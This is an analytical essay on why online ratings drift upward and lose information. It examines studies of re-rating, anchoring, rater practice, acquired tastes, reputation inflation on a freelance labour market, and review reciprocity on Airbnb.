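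Amatriain's results weakly suggest that ratings fall when people rate the same item again. Marin and colleagues list 3 stars becoming 2 and 4 stars becoming 3 as the most frequent changes, but they give no figures for the opposite changes, so the average may have fallen by very little.

Even a clear shift in ratings can be an illusion if researchers choose films by their first score. Suppose the viewer with the usual scores rates a large set of films whose usual score is 4. The first time, an eighth of them get 5 stars by chance. If a researcher asks for second ratings of only these films, their average will drop from 5 to 4. The drop occurs because the researcher selected films whose first ratings were high by chance, not because the viewer became stricter.

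Forgetting could produce much the same pattern as chance does after selection. People who re-rate a film from memory may have lost the details that made it wonderful or dreadful, and so rate it closer to the middle of the scale, changing 5s to 4s and 1s to 2s. But forgetting doesn't always make ratings less consistent. Someone who has forgotten most of the film but remembers giving it 4 stars will probably give it 4 again. Jasberg and Sizov's distractors counter memory of the earlier rating, but a fading memory of the film would need a different remedy, such as showing it again.

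These experiments therefore show that single ratings are unreliable, but they provide little evidence about whether people's standards change. To show that standards change, a researcher would have to choose items without regard to their first ratings, have people experience them again, and find that the average rating had shifted. Even then, the shift might have occurred because people enjoyed the items more or less than before.

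### Numbers that people see before they rate

Many sites display a predicted score or other people's average next to the stars a user clicks. In another part of their study, Cosley and colleagues showed altered predictions to MovieLens users. The users' ratings moved towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate, although users could tell that a system was manipulating its predictions.

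According to the University of Michigan slides, showing people a good prediction also made them agree more with their own earlier ratings. This may be an improvement if the prediction reminds people of how they felt about the film. But if a site displays 4 to someone who gave 4 last year, and the person just accepts the suggestion, the second rating adds hardly any new information and makes the person seem more consistent than they are.

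Marin and colleagues describe a pattern from psychology in which people move toward existing ratings that are close to their own impression and away from ratings that are far from it. A viewer who would have given a film 3.5 stars may settle for the displayed 4, while someone who hated it may give it 1 star instead of 2 in protest. They also warn of a feedback loop in which the displayed average influences new ratings, and those ratings then change the average that the next visitor sees.

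A site that starts displaying predicted ratings can therefore shift its scores within a week, even if users' tastes and their standards for a 4-star film stay the same. The shift should largely disappear from new ratings if the site removes the display, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change in standards. The shifted ratings remain in the records, however, so anyone who later compares old scores with new ones needs to know which predictions users saw when they gave them.

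A person's own previous rating may have a similar influence. Koren suggested this as one cause of the daily swings in Netflix scores. It could distort an evening's ratings, but it is unlikely to explain a trend over years. If each score carries over a fifth of the previous score's error, a film rated one star too high raises the next score by 0.2 stars, the one after by 0.04, and the one after that by less than 0.01. Scores that are too low reduce later scores in the same way. A sustained rise in the average would therefore need another cause.

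### Scores that rise as judges gain practice

In a 2018 study, Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema found that people who evaluate one thing after another tend to give higher scores as they go on. The items were mostly different each time, so the researchers could not compare repeated ratings of the same item and had to show instead that the later items were no better than the earlier ones.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment in which 168 students read and rated ten short stories, one a day, over two weeks. Each student got the stories in random order, so the average quality was the same every day. Across the 1,572 ratings, later ones still tended to be higher. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not think their scores had become more favourable.

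O'Connor and Cheema explain the rise by suggesting that judging gets easier with practice, but judges credit the ease to the story, which then seems better than it would have on the first day. In a further online experiment, the task felt easier as people rated more stories, and this growing ease went with higher scores. The result supports their explanation but does not quite prove it, since other things also grow with each story, such as familiarity with the experiment or a wish to be kind to the researchers.

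The explanation also makes it hard to separate satisfaction from the rating standard. If the practised reader enjoys the tenth story more because reading and judging have become pleasant, then satisfaction has risen and the higher score is accurate. If the reader enjoys it no more than before but needs less convincing to give it a high mark, the standard has fallen. Asking the students did not settle which had happened, because they had not noticed any change.

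O'Connor and Cheema found similar rises over many years rather than two weeks. In 5,511 scores that the three regular judges of *Dancing with the Stars* gave over 20 seasons, each judge's average rose from season to season. Because the dancers might have improved, the researchers accounted for the professional partners' experience and looked separately at partners who had appeared in both early and late seasons. Guest judges' scores showed no upward trend, according to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*. This is evidence against better dancing as the explanation, since guests should have noticed it too. But there were fewer guest scores than regular ones, which weakens the evidence because a small rise is easy to miss in a small sample.

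University teachers became more generous too. When an instructor taught the same course repeatedly, the average grade rose from B+ to A− over about 20 offerings. On the usual American scale, where a B+ is worth 3.3 points and an A− 3.7, that is about 0.02 points per offering, too little to notice from one semester to the next. The researchers ruled out general grade inflation over the same years and improvement in the students or the teaching. The two accounts give different sizes for the dataset (991 course sections according to the Association for Psychological Science, 1,854 courses according to the University of Virginia), but both say that grades rose with repetition.

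The grades and the dance scores are the best evidence here for a lasting change within the same rater, because the rise persisted across the breaks between semesters and seasons. But these raters judge as part of their job and may have had other reasons to become more lenient. A teacher may tire of complaints about grades, and a judge may come to like the people on the show. Most such reasons don't apply to the short-story ratings, but those cover only two weeks. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, but together they make a lasting effect of practice fairly plausible.

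O'Connor and Cheema also studied ordinary customers. They followed 865 of Amazon's top reviewers, each with 10 to 100 reviews, and found that scores rose from one review to the next even after they controlled for product quality. The University of Virginia quotes O'Connor as saying that the pattern looked linear across all the studies. A slow, steady rise cannot explain a sudden jump like Netflix's in early 2004.

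### When reviewers become connoisseurs

Experience can also change what people like. In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied 15 million reviews from two beer sites, a wine site, and Amazon's film and fine-food pages. They give the example of hops, which make beer bitter. Newcomers often dislike the taste, but the highest-rated beers on the site RateBeer tend to be the hoppiest.

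The model has five levels of experience, each with its own version of the baseline and the interaction. Users can move up through the levels but never down. They may start at a high level or remain at a low one for years. The program tries the possible times for each user to move up and picks those that give the smallest prediction errors. It then re-estimates each level's version from the reviews now assigned to that level, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

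In an alternative model, the whole community moves through five stages on the same dates. If people change mainly because fashions change, this model should predict ratings as well as the model in which each user moves at their own pace, but it predicted them less accurately. The table gives the mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) on users' most recent reviews, with all scores converted to a scale of up to 5.

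| Reviews | No change over time | Whole community changes together | Each user changes at their own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| RateBeer | 0.496 | 0.458 | 0.406 |
| Amazon fine foods | 1.582 | 1.529 | 1.475 |
| Amazon films | 1.379 | 1.371 | 1.051 |
| CellarTracker (wine) | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

On average, personal timing lowered the squared error by 14% compared with the model without change, and by 10% compared with the community model. Two people's ratings were most alike when they had reached the same level, even if they reached it years apart. McAuley and Leskovec note that "experience" is only their interpretation. The level changes in one direction as people write more reviews, so it could also reflect growing familiarity with the site's conventions.

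McAuley and Leskovec found that beginners and experts differed by up to half a star on particular beers, although their average ratings did not differ significantly. Experts gave higher scores than beginners to almost all strong ales and lower scores to almost all lagers. A general rise or fall in standards would not easily explain this pattern, because it should move the ratings of lagers and ales in the same direction. They conclude that some beers are an acquired taste.

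Another possibility is that experts spread their scores more widely. Suppose a beginner gives a typical lager 3 stars and a typical strong ale 4, while an expert gives them 2.75 and 4.25. Both average 3.5. The expert may have come to like strong ale more and lager less, or may simply use more of the scale to express the same preference. In Koren's model, using more of the scale would be a change in the user's scale factor. McAuley and Leskovec rejected this explanation because the overall variance of experts' ratings was no larger than that of beginners' ratings.

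That check may not be enough, because McAuley and Leskovec also found that experts agree more closely with one another about the same product. If experts' scores differ more between products but vary less within each product, the two changes can cancel and leave the overall variance the same. A reversal, such as a beer that beginners dislike and experts like, would be better evidence of changed taste. McAuley and Leskovec looked for such products and found almost none. Experts gave even higher ratings to products that beginners already liked, and even lower ratings to those beginners already disliked. Some of this is surely taste, but experts using more of the rating scale would produce a very similar pattern.

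Part of the difference between the lowest and highest experience levels also comes from comparing different people, rather than the same people at different times. Users who gained experience slowly were more likely to leave the sites, and others behaved like experts from their first review.

McAuley and Leskovec found no difference in average ratings, whereas O'Connor and Cheema found that Amazon reviewers' scores kept rising. These results may still be compatible, because O'Connor and Cheema followed individual reviewers and accounted for product quality, while McAuley and Leskovec compared the plain averages of two groups. Experienced reviewers may have become slightly more lenient but also moved on to obscure products that deserve lower scores, and the two effects could cancel out in the averages. A more direct test would be to serve experienced reviewers some of the beers they had rated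 as beginners, without telling them which beers these were. Higher scores for both lagers and ales would suggest leniency, while higher scores for ales alone would suggest a change in taste or a wider use of the scale.

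## How much of the rise in marketplace ratings comes from lower standards?

The Netflix data contained no comments or private feedback, but the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied has both. The researchers check the public score against these alternative measures of satisfaction. If the public score rises much faster than the alternative measure, the difference is probably reputation inflation, which means that scores rise without raters becoming more satisfied.

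### A rise in five marketplaces

The figures cover contracts worth more than $10, which leaves out most trial runs and mistakes. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and nearly half of that rise, 0.53 stars, came in 2007. The share of contracts rated a perfect 5 grew from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end. Employers regularly gave 3 stars or fewer in the early years but almost never did in 2016.

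Filippas and colleagues also obtained scores from four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site where people rent out a durable good, and a marketplace for services. The averages rose in all four, but by a few tenths of a star at most, since they were already high when the data began. The services marketplace assigns a nearby provider to each customer, so better choices by customers cannot explain the rise there, though providers may have improved. The researchers had no alternative measure for these four sites and did not estimate how much of the rise was inflation.

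### Turning comments into stars

For the labour market, they first learn how many stars went with which comments in an early period. They then use this to predict the stars for later comments, and compare the predictions with the stars employers actually gave.

Suppose half of all employers initially write "great work" and give 4.5 stars on average, while the other half write "fine" and give 3.5, so the overall average is 4.0. Years later, 70% write "great work", 30% write "fine", and the overall average is 4.8. If each comment still came with the same average rating, the overall average would be 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 4.2. The method therefore attributes 0.2 of the 0.8-star rise to happier employers, whose comments have improved, and the other 0.6, or 75%, to inflation.

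In general, the estimate is

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(s_k - \hat s(a_k)\big)$$

where *N* is the number of later contracts, $s_k$ is the number of stars on contract *k*, $a_k$ is the comment, and $\hat s$ is the early-period rule that turns a comment into stars.

Real comments vary too much for a simple list of phrases, so the researchers trained a program to predict a comment's star rating from its words. It counts single words and two- or three-word phrases, and gives more weight to those that are rare in other comments. The researchers tried many settings and chose the ones that best predicted the ratings of comments not used in training.

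For the main estimate, they trained the program on 1,492 comments from the first quarter of the data, when the average was 3.96 stars. (These are quarterly averages, so they differ from the monthly ones above.) By early 2016 the average had reached 4.86, but the program predicted only 4.25 from that period's comments. Inflation therefore accounts for 4.86 − 4.25 = 0.61 stars of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%. The other 0.29 stars come from more favourable comments, so employers probably also became more satisfied.

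Filippas and colleagues then repeated this with a new program trained on 10,555 comments from a later and longer period. Employers were already more lenient by then, so the new program gave the earliest comments about 0.36 stars more than employers had. They subtracted this excess from all the program's predictions, which lowers the prediction for early 2016 from 4.71 to 4.35 stars and leaves 0.51 stars of inflation, or 56.6% of the rise. By this estimate, about 0.36 stars of the inflation came before or during the training period and 0.15 came after it.

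### Why the estimates differ

The improvement in the comments is worth 0.29 stars according to the program trained early and 0.39 according to the one trained later. One reason for the difference is that the method subtracts the same 0.36 from every prediction, although ratings cannot have risen equally for all comments. A comment that already went with 4.9 stars could gain only 0.1. The amount of training data may also matter. A program trained on few comments tends to predict ratings close to the average, so its predictions rise too little when comments improve, and the method counts the shortfall as inflation.

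In a 2017 version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise to lower standards. Since this is a minimum, it is compatible with the later figures. In the December 2020 draft, which contains both the 67.7% and 56.6% figures, they did not explain why the estimate went up. In the abstract of the 2022 published version, they attributed "much of the observed increase" to inflation and gave no percentage.

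### Could happier employers produce the same gap?

Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as lower limits because comments can inflate too. Employers may now write "great" about work they would once have called "good", and one employer in the data praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If praise in the comments has risen more than satisfaction has, the method underestimates inflation.

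But the method can also overestimate inflation, because comments are an imprecise sign of satisfaction. Suppose standards in the invented market above have not changed. Satisfied employers always give 5 stars, and dissatisfied ones give 3. Satisfied employers write "great work" three times out of four, and dissatisfied ones write it one time in four, perhaps out of politeness. At first, half the employers are satisfied, so the average rating is 4.0. Ratings average 4.5 stars when the comment is "great work" and 3.5 when it is "fine". Later, 90% of employers are satisfied, so the average rating is 4.8 and 70% of comments are "great work". These are the same figures as before, so the method again attributes 75% of the rise to inflation, although all of it comes from greater satisfaction.

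To rule out this case, the researchers assume that each level of satisfaction corresponds to its own level of the alternative measure. Comments cannot fully meet this condition, because two equally happy employers may write very different things. The size of the error depends on what share of a real improvement appears in the predicted scores. The table applies several possible values of this share to the main estimate, a 0.29-star rise in predicted scores.

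| Share of real improvement that the predictions capture | Rise due to satisfaction | Rise due to inflation | Inflation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.29 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Three quarters | 0.39 | 0.51 | 57% |
| Half | 0.58 | 0.32 | 36% |
| About a third | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |

There could be no inflation only if the predictions missed two thirds of the real improvement. That seems like a lot, since the researchers say the program's predictions are mostly close to the real scores. It would be less surprising if they missed a quarter or even half, so I would treat 68% as one plausible value rather than a minimum.

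The method also works only if words keep their meaning. If busy employers gradually began to write "thanks" where they once would have written a paragraph of praise, the predicted scores would fall even though the employers were just as happy. Filippas and colleagues have no evidence of such a change, and they got similar results with other training periods and algorithms. They also checked whether the set of employers who comment had changed. About 79% of those who gave stars also left a comment, and this share showed no trend. Commenters gave somewhat higher scores than other employers, but the difference stayed about the same over the years.

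A simpler check compares the star ratings that accompanied identical sentences in 2008 and 2015. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores also rose for other common negative sentences, such as "would not hire again", and for positive ones such as "good job".

This comparison does not need a prediction program, and the problem in the invented market affects blunt sentences less. Hardly any satisfied employer writes "would not hire again", so having more satisfied employers should barely change the stars given with it. The result for "terrible" is a little harder to interpret because people may have started to use the word for smaller failings, in which case some of the extra star would be fair. But it would be odd if all of these sentences had become milder in meaning at the same time.

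### What employers answered in private

The platform added a question to the end of the feedback form and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or other employers. At first the question was "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?", with four possible answers.

About 15% of employers gave one of the two unfavourable answers in private, but fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public during the same period. The table shows employers' public star ratings for each private answer.

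| Would you hire this freelancer again? | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more | Gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | nearly all | 95.7% |

Filippas and colleagues describe the 28.4% as "4 or more stars" in one place and as more than 4 in another. Their histogram supports "4 or more"; the figure for strictly more than 4 is 23.9%. About half of the employers who privately said they would "definitely not" or "probably not" rehire someone gave that person at least 4 stars in public. Employers almost never gave a favourable private answer and a bad public score.

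Some of these employers may not have been kinder in public than in private. The public score combines six criteria, so an employer could honestly give good marks for most of them and still not want to rehire someone whose designs were dull. But that does not easily explain the 15.7% who would definitely not rehire the freelancer and still gave a perfect or nearly perfect score.

The table compares public and private answers at one time, so it cannot show whether the gap was growing. To measure that, the researchers used a later version of the private question, in which employers rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the freelancer. This version began in June 2014. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. By the end, the percentage changes in the two scores since the first month differed by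 3.5 percentage points.

The fall in private scores is good evidence of inflation because imprecision, which is a problem with the comments, cannot easily explain it. If employers had become more satisfied, even a very imprecise private score should have risen, though by too little. The fall also suggests that comments inflated, because the scores predicted from them rose over the same months.

Nine months is a short time, however, and employers may have answered the private question cautiously at first, then more frankly as they came to trust the promise of secrecy. The private score would then fall even if employers were just as satisfied. Filippas and colleagues made several checks. The share of public raters who also answered in private stayed near 81%. Employers who gave low private scores also ticked fitting reasons, such as missed deadlines, so they apparently understood the scale.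 Public scores did not jump when the private question appeared, as they might have if employers had moved their complaints there. None of these checks rules out increasing frankness. The private answers also stopped being a safe comparison in March 2015, when the platform announced that it would show averages of them on freelancers' profiles.

### Are different people rating different work?

Part of the rise could be a composition effect. For instance, employers might increasingly have rehired freelancers they already liked, or the site might have attracted more of the kinds of work that usually earn high scores. To test this, Filippas and colleagues drew the chart of average scores again for separate groups of contracts:

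- the first contract of each employer, and the first of each freelancer
- contracts of employers or freelancers with more than four earlier ones
- the first contract between an employer and a freelancer, and later contracts between the same two
- jobs worth less than $100, and jobs worth more than $1,000
- the two most common kinds of task

Scores rose in a very similar way in every group. Repeat contracts started from a higher average, as expected when employers choose people they know. But scores also rose strongly on first contracts between an employer and a freelancer, so repeat hiring cannot be the main cause. O'Connor and Cheema found that judges become more generous with practice, but this cannot be the main cause either, because scores also rose among employers rating their first freelancer, who had no practice on the site.

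These comparisons do not show whether satisfaction rose within each group. The makeup of a group can also change. For example, new employers in 2015 may have been easier to please than those in 2007. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* reports that newcomers are less prone to inflate ratings, yet the scores first-time employers gave rose here almost as much as everyone else's. These employers may have learned what a normal score was from other sites or from the profiles they looked at before hiring.

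The researchers also checked whether strict employers had left and lenient ones had stayed. For every employer who gave feedback in January or February 2009, they calculated how far the stars exceeded the score predicted from the comments, then looked at which of these employers were also active in other months. If strict employers had tended to leave, those still active years later would have been unusually generous with stars in 2009, relative to their comments. The researchers found no such trend, and other starting periods gave the same result. This makes it more likely that individual employers lowered their standards. A more direct test would follow the same employers over many years and compare each employer's stars with their comments.

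### Do inflated scores still inform?

A shift in standards can make ratings less useful because the scale ends at 5. If every employer added half a star to every score, a freelancer who deserved 4.8 and one who deserved 5 would both get 5, and no later correction could separate them. Without the upper limit, the ranking of freelancers would stay the same, and a platform could subtract the half star. This crowding of scores at the highest value, which hides differences in satisfaction, is called top-censoring. The same loss occurs when scores rise because employers are more satisfied.

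One way to measure the loss is entropy, which is the average amount one learns from seeing an outcome. If a share *p* of contracts gets a perfect score, the entropy of "perfect or not" is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of whether a score is perfect is 0.91 bits when 33% of scores are perfect and 0.61 bits when 85% are, about a third less. But entropy only measures how unpredictable the scores are. It would be high even if employers chose their stars by tossing a coin, and those scores would contain no information about the freelancer.

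Filippas and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between freelancers. For each quarter, they compared the scores of freelancers who had completed at least two jobs. The scores probably reflect something about the freelancers if the same people keep getting high or low ones, but are mostly noise if each person's scores vary as much as everyone's. The share of the variation that differences between freelancers could not explain rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016.

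Taken at face value, this is a large loss. Suppose a freelancer's only score so far is half a star above the average. In 2007 an employer should have expected the next score to be about 0.34 stars above average, because 68% of the variation in scores came from differences between freelancers. In 2016 the employer should have expected only 0.15. Judging a freelancer as reliably as in 2007 would take about five times as many ratings.

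The true loss may be smaller, for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that freelancers differed as much in quality in 2016 as they did in 2007. If the worst had left, scores would differ less between freelancers because their quality differed less. Second, a freelancer's average over a few jobs contains some of the noise in those jobs' scores. If scores were pure noise, about half of the variation would still seem to come from differences between people if everyone had two jobs in a quarter, but only a tenth would if everyone had ten. The unexplained share could therefore have risen just because freelancers were getting more jobs per quarter as the site grew. The researchers got similar results with other minimum numbers of jobs, so this second effect is unlikely to explain most of the change.

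Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, reach a much more favourable result for eBay, where buyers can rate a seller as positive, neutral or negative. They followed sellers who first listed an item in March 2011. In their model, each seller is of either high or low quality, and buyers are more likely to leave a rating if the purchase taught them something new about the seller, and less willing to report bad experiences than good ones. They set the model's parameters partly from eBay's records and partly from a survey of online shoppers, who thought a new seller had about a 70% chance of being good.

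In their simulations, a buyer could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a seller was good or bad after 25 sales, which produced only about 17 ratings. Buyers learned quickly even though the ratings were biased towards good experiences, and they would have learned faster if every buyer had left a rating.

Ratings can be informative even when most are positive. As a hypothetical example, suppose good sellers get a negative rating 1% of the time and bad sellers 20% of the time. A good seller then has an 84% chance of getting 17 ratings with no negatives, and a bad seller has only about a 2% chance. If 70% of new sellers are good, a seller with this record has about a 99% chance of being good.

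But the buyer needs to know how rare negative ratings are. Filippas and colleagues cite figures from 2015 in which the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. A seller with 98% is therefore in the bottom tenth, though an inexperienced buyer may well think that score is excellent.

The estimate by Hui and colleagues is consistent with the evidence of a loss in the labour market. It measures how fast buyers could learn at one time, not whether they had learned faster in earlier years. Buyers in the model also have an easier task than employers, because there are only two kinds of seller. Someone buying a phone case mainly wants to avoid the bad kind. An employer choosing between ten freelancers with perfect scores wants to know which is best, and 17 five-star ratings would not help with that. Many freelancers also complete far fewer jobs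 than an eBay seller completes sales, so an employer may have only two or three scores to go by.

Scores can also become less informative without any change in standards. *Harvesting Ratings*, an economic model of online markets, describes newcomers who charge low prices at first to collect good ratings. Their buyers may be satisfied with what they got for the price, but their scores are a poor guide to the newcomer's quality. In the model, this makes consumers reluctant to buy even from newcomers with good ratings, and some good firms then never enter the market. Private feedback would not detect the problem, because these buyers would report the same satisfaction in private.

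## Why do marketplace raters become more lenient?

In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, many employers gave kinder ratings in public than in private, and over the years the same comment came with increasingly high star ratings. Filippas and colleagues explain this by arguing that an honest bad score harms the freelancer, and that part of this harm, the reflected cost, comes back to the employer as guilt, complaints, or a freelancer who will not cooperate in future. Strict employers may also find it harder to hire, because freelancers can look up the scores an employer has given to others.

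Freelancers on this site cannot retaliate against a bad rating by giving one back, because the platform hides both ratings until both sides have submitted them or the 14 days allowed for rating have passed.

### When honesty is worth the cost

Filippas and colleagues turn this idea into a simple model. A high-quality worker does a job well with probability $q_H$, and a low-quality worker with the lower probability $q_L$. A share $\theta$ of all workers are high-quality, but employers cannot tell which ones. Workers and employers meet at random, and after each job the employer gives a good or bad rating. The next employer sees only the latest rating and pays the average value of a job done by a worker with that rating, where a good job is worth 1 and a bad job 0.

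The wage penalty $\Delta w$ is how much less a worker earns on the next job after a bad rating than after a good one. An employer who got a good job has no reason to lie about it. After a bad job, telling the truth brings the employer a benefit *b*, such as the satisfaction of being honest or recognition as an accurate reviewer. It also brings a reflected cost of $c\,\Delta w$, where *c* measures how strongly this employer feels the worker's loss. The employer tells the truth only if

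$$b > c\,\Delta w$$

The penalty depends on how honest employers are in general. If *p* is the share of employers who tell the truth after a bad job, then

$$\Delta w(p) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k - pk^2}, \qquad k = \theta(1-q_H) + (1-\theta)(1-q_L)$$

Here *k* is the share of jobs that turn out badly. The numerator is the variance in quality among workers. If all workers were equally good, no one could learn anything about a worker from a rating, so a bad rating would not harm the worker.

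Employers differ in *c*. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of employers whose *c* is at most *x*. The market settles where

$$p = F\!\left(\frac{b}{\Delta w(p)}\right)$$

*p* appears on both sides because employers' honesty depends on the penalty, which in turn depends on their honesty.

### A worked example

Suppose half the workers are high-quality and do 80% of their jobs well, while the other half do 20% well. Then *k* = 0.5, and the penalty is 0.09/(0.5 − 0.25*p*). Let *b* be 1, and let *c* be spread evenly between 0 and 10, so that *F*(*x*) = *x*/10. The condition becomes *p* = (0.5 − 0.25*p*)/0.9, which gives *p* ≈ 0.43, so only about 43% of employers would give a bad job a bad rating. The good jobs, half of the total, all get good ratings, and so do about 57% of the bad ones, so about 78% of ratings are good. If everyone were honest, the same workers doing the same work would get 50% good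 ratings.

Filippas and colleagues call *c* a fraction of the worker's loss, although their example includes values well above 1. Only the ratio of *c* to *b* matters, so the result would be the same with *c* between 0 and 1 and *b* = 0.1.

The next table keeps everything else fixed and changes the benefit of honesty.

| Benefit of honesty, *b* | Employers who would report a bad job | Wage penalty | Good ratings |
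|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 100% | 0.360 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.280 | 64% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.230 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.205 | 88% |

Reluctance to harm the person being rated may help explain why scores cluster near the top on some sites more than on others. A passenger who gives a driver 2 stars may endanger the driver's income, while a 2-star rating for a famous film harms nobody the rater will meet. Restaurant reviewers on Yelp also have more reason to be honest, because the site gives badges to its top reviewers. Filippas and colleagues therefore expect the worst inflation on sites where individuals deal with each other, such as Uber and Airbnb, and little on sites that rate products.

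They also use the model to describe how inflation develops if everyone starts out honest and, after each round, the employers who just had a bad job reconsider whether honesty is worth it. In the example, the share of good ratings then goes from 50% to 68%, 75%, 77% and 78% in successive rounds. The labour market's scores also rose quickly at first and more slowly later. But this is weak support for the model, because the rise of any average towards a maximum of 5 stars has to slow down eventually.

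### Does a bad score cost more as scores rise?

Filippas and colleagues describe rating inflation as a ratchet. Employers avoid giving low scores, so low scores become rare, which makes each one more damaging and gives employers even more reason not to give them. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) gives a similar account, in which the score that counts as bad keeps rising until nearly all ratings are positive.

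The equation for the basic model implies the opposite. In the example, the wage penalty is 0.36 when everyone is honest, 0.23 in equilibrium, and would be 0.18 if everyone lied. The penalty shrinks because a worker with a good rating earns less as more bad jobs get good ratings, 0.68 at first and 0.55 later. A worker with a bad rating always earns 0.32, because only bad jobs get bad ratings, however few of them do.

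Each false good rating therefore slightly weakens the incentive to give another. If the penalty had stayed at 0.36, only 28% of employers would have remained honest, and 86% of ratings would have been good instead of 78%. Ratings inflate in the basic model because everyone starts out honest, although most employers would be better off hiding a bad job, and they take time to adjust. The pressure from the penalty does not grow as they do so.

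Filippas and colleagues address this in an appendix by adding a third outcome, a disaster that leaves the employer worse off than if nothing had been delivered. Only low-quality workers cause disasters, and they do so occasionally. The researchers assume that employers always report disasters but may still hide that a job was merely poor.

As employers stop reporting poor jobs, disasters make up a growing share of the bad ratings. If employers report only disasters, every worker with a bad rating is low-quality. The wage after a bad rating now falls as scores inflate, as it must for the verbal account to hold.

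But an employer who wants to spare the worker compares the wages after a bad and a good rating, and the wage after a good rating can fall too. If *d* is the probability that a low-quality worker causes a disaster, the gap is certain to widen only when

$$\frac{q_L}{q_H} > 1 - d$$

This condition is odd because it means that, among jobs that don't end in disaster, low-quality workers do a larger share well than high-quality workers do. Few real freelancers are likely to do either brilliant or disastrous work with little in between.

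When the condition fails, the gap can move in either direction. Suppose that in the worked example, low-quality workers cause a disaster in one job out of ten. When all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating is 60 percentage points more likely to be high-quality than a worker with a bad one. This gap, which determines the wage penalty, shrinks to about 41 points when only a quarter of employers still report poor work, then grows to about 53 points when none do. The ratchet would therefore start only after most employers had stopped reporting poor work, so it could not explain the rapid early inflation.

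A scale with more than two scores could make the verbal account more plausible. In early 2007, when the average was 3.74, a 4-star score was better than most freelancers could expect. From 2014 to 2016, fewer than 9% of contracts received 4 stars or less, so the same score put a freelancer near the bottom. An employer who would happily have given 4 stars in 2007 might hesitate to in 2015. A model with only "good" and "bad" scores cannot represent a score that changes from good to bad. The verbal account may still be right, but the equations do not yet establish it.

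### When the platform published the private scores

In March 2015, the labour market began showing the average of each freelancer's private 0-to-10 scores on their profile, a change that helps to test whether reflected costs matter. The platform updated each average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers could not tell which employer had given which score unless all five had given the lowest score or all had given the highest.

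The platform hoped employers would stay candid if nobody could trace their answers. Employers who feared only complaints or retaliation would have had no reason to change their private scores. But a low score could now make it harder for a freelancer to find work, so employers who wanted to avoid that would have had a new reason to be generous.

Private scores began to rise as soon as the platform published them. To check whether employers had become happier, Filippas and colleagues again compared the scores with predictions from the comments, this time using a program trained on private scores from before the change. The predictions hardly changed, but the actual scores rose.

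Across nearly 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual and predicted scores was 0.133 points higher on average after the change. Among employers and freelancers with fewer than 25 contracts each, the increase was 0.167. Comparing each employer in this smaller group with their own earlier ratings gives an increase of 0.138, so most of the rise came from individual employers becoming more generous.

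These averages don't show that ratings kept rising. When the researchers allow for both a jump and a trend, they find an immediate increase of 0.067 points and a further rise of 0.011 points each month. After a year, that would add up to about 0.20 points.

The increase of 0.133 is modest, about what would happen if one employer in eight gave one point more. The later trend, converted to a scale of 1 to 5 stars, is about 0.05 stars a year, a little slower than the main estimate of inflation in the public scores. But better work does not easily explain the timing, because most employers who rated in the first weeks had hired their freelancers before the new averages were available and could not have used them to choose.

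Because freelancers could not normally trace a low score, the rise points to a reluctance to harm them rather than a fear of retaliation. The evidence has two weaknesses. The platform changed the rule for everyone at once, so no employers kept the old rule for comparison. The predictions from comments partly make up for this, but they may miss part of any real improvement in satisfaction. A freelancer with only a few clients might also still guess which of them had been unhappy, especially after a difficult project.

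Filippas and colleagues also suggest another explanation. Once the private scores mattered, freelancers had a reason to tell employers so. Some employers may have raised their scores because freelancers pressured them. Others may have done so after learning how much damage a low score could do, which would still be reluctance to harm. Either could produce the slow rise after the initial jump, as word spread from one contract to the next. The researchers leave separating these explanations to future work.

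### Returning favours and taking revenge

On sites that publish each rating as soon as it is submitted, reciprocity could make people more generous. A host might praise a guest in the hope of getting praise back, and a guest might keep quiet about a dirty kitchen for fear of what the host would write. According to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), Airbnb published reviews this way until July 2014, and guests and hosts had 30 days to write them.

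In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested another rule in May and June 2014. For a randomly chosen group, Airbnb hid each review until the guest and host had both written one or the review period had ended. The share of guests' ratings that were 5 stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

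The average score that guests gave fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star, partly because hiding the reviews also prevented retaliation. Holtz and Fradkin report that guests gave 31% fewer 1-star ratings under the new rule. Reciprocity had raised some scores and lowered others, so the effects of reducing it partly cancelled out in the average.

When Airbnb extended the rule to the whole site in July, the share of 5-star ratings fell and the shares of 3 and 4 stars rose, much as in the experiment. This suggests that the experiment's few weeks were long enough for people to realise that they could be frank. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the more honest feedback did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor sellers stay in a market because buyers cannot identify them.

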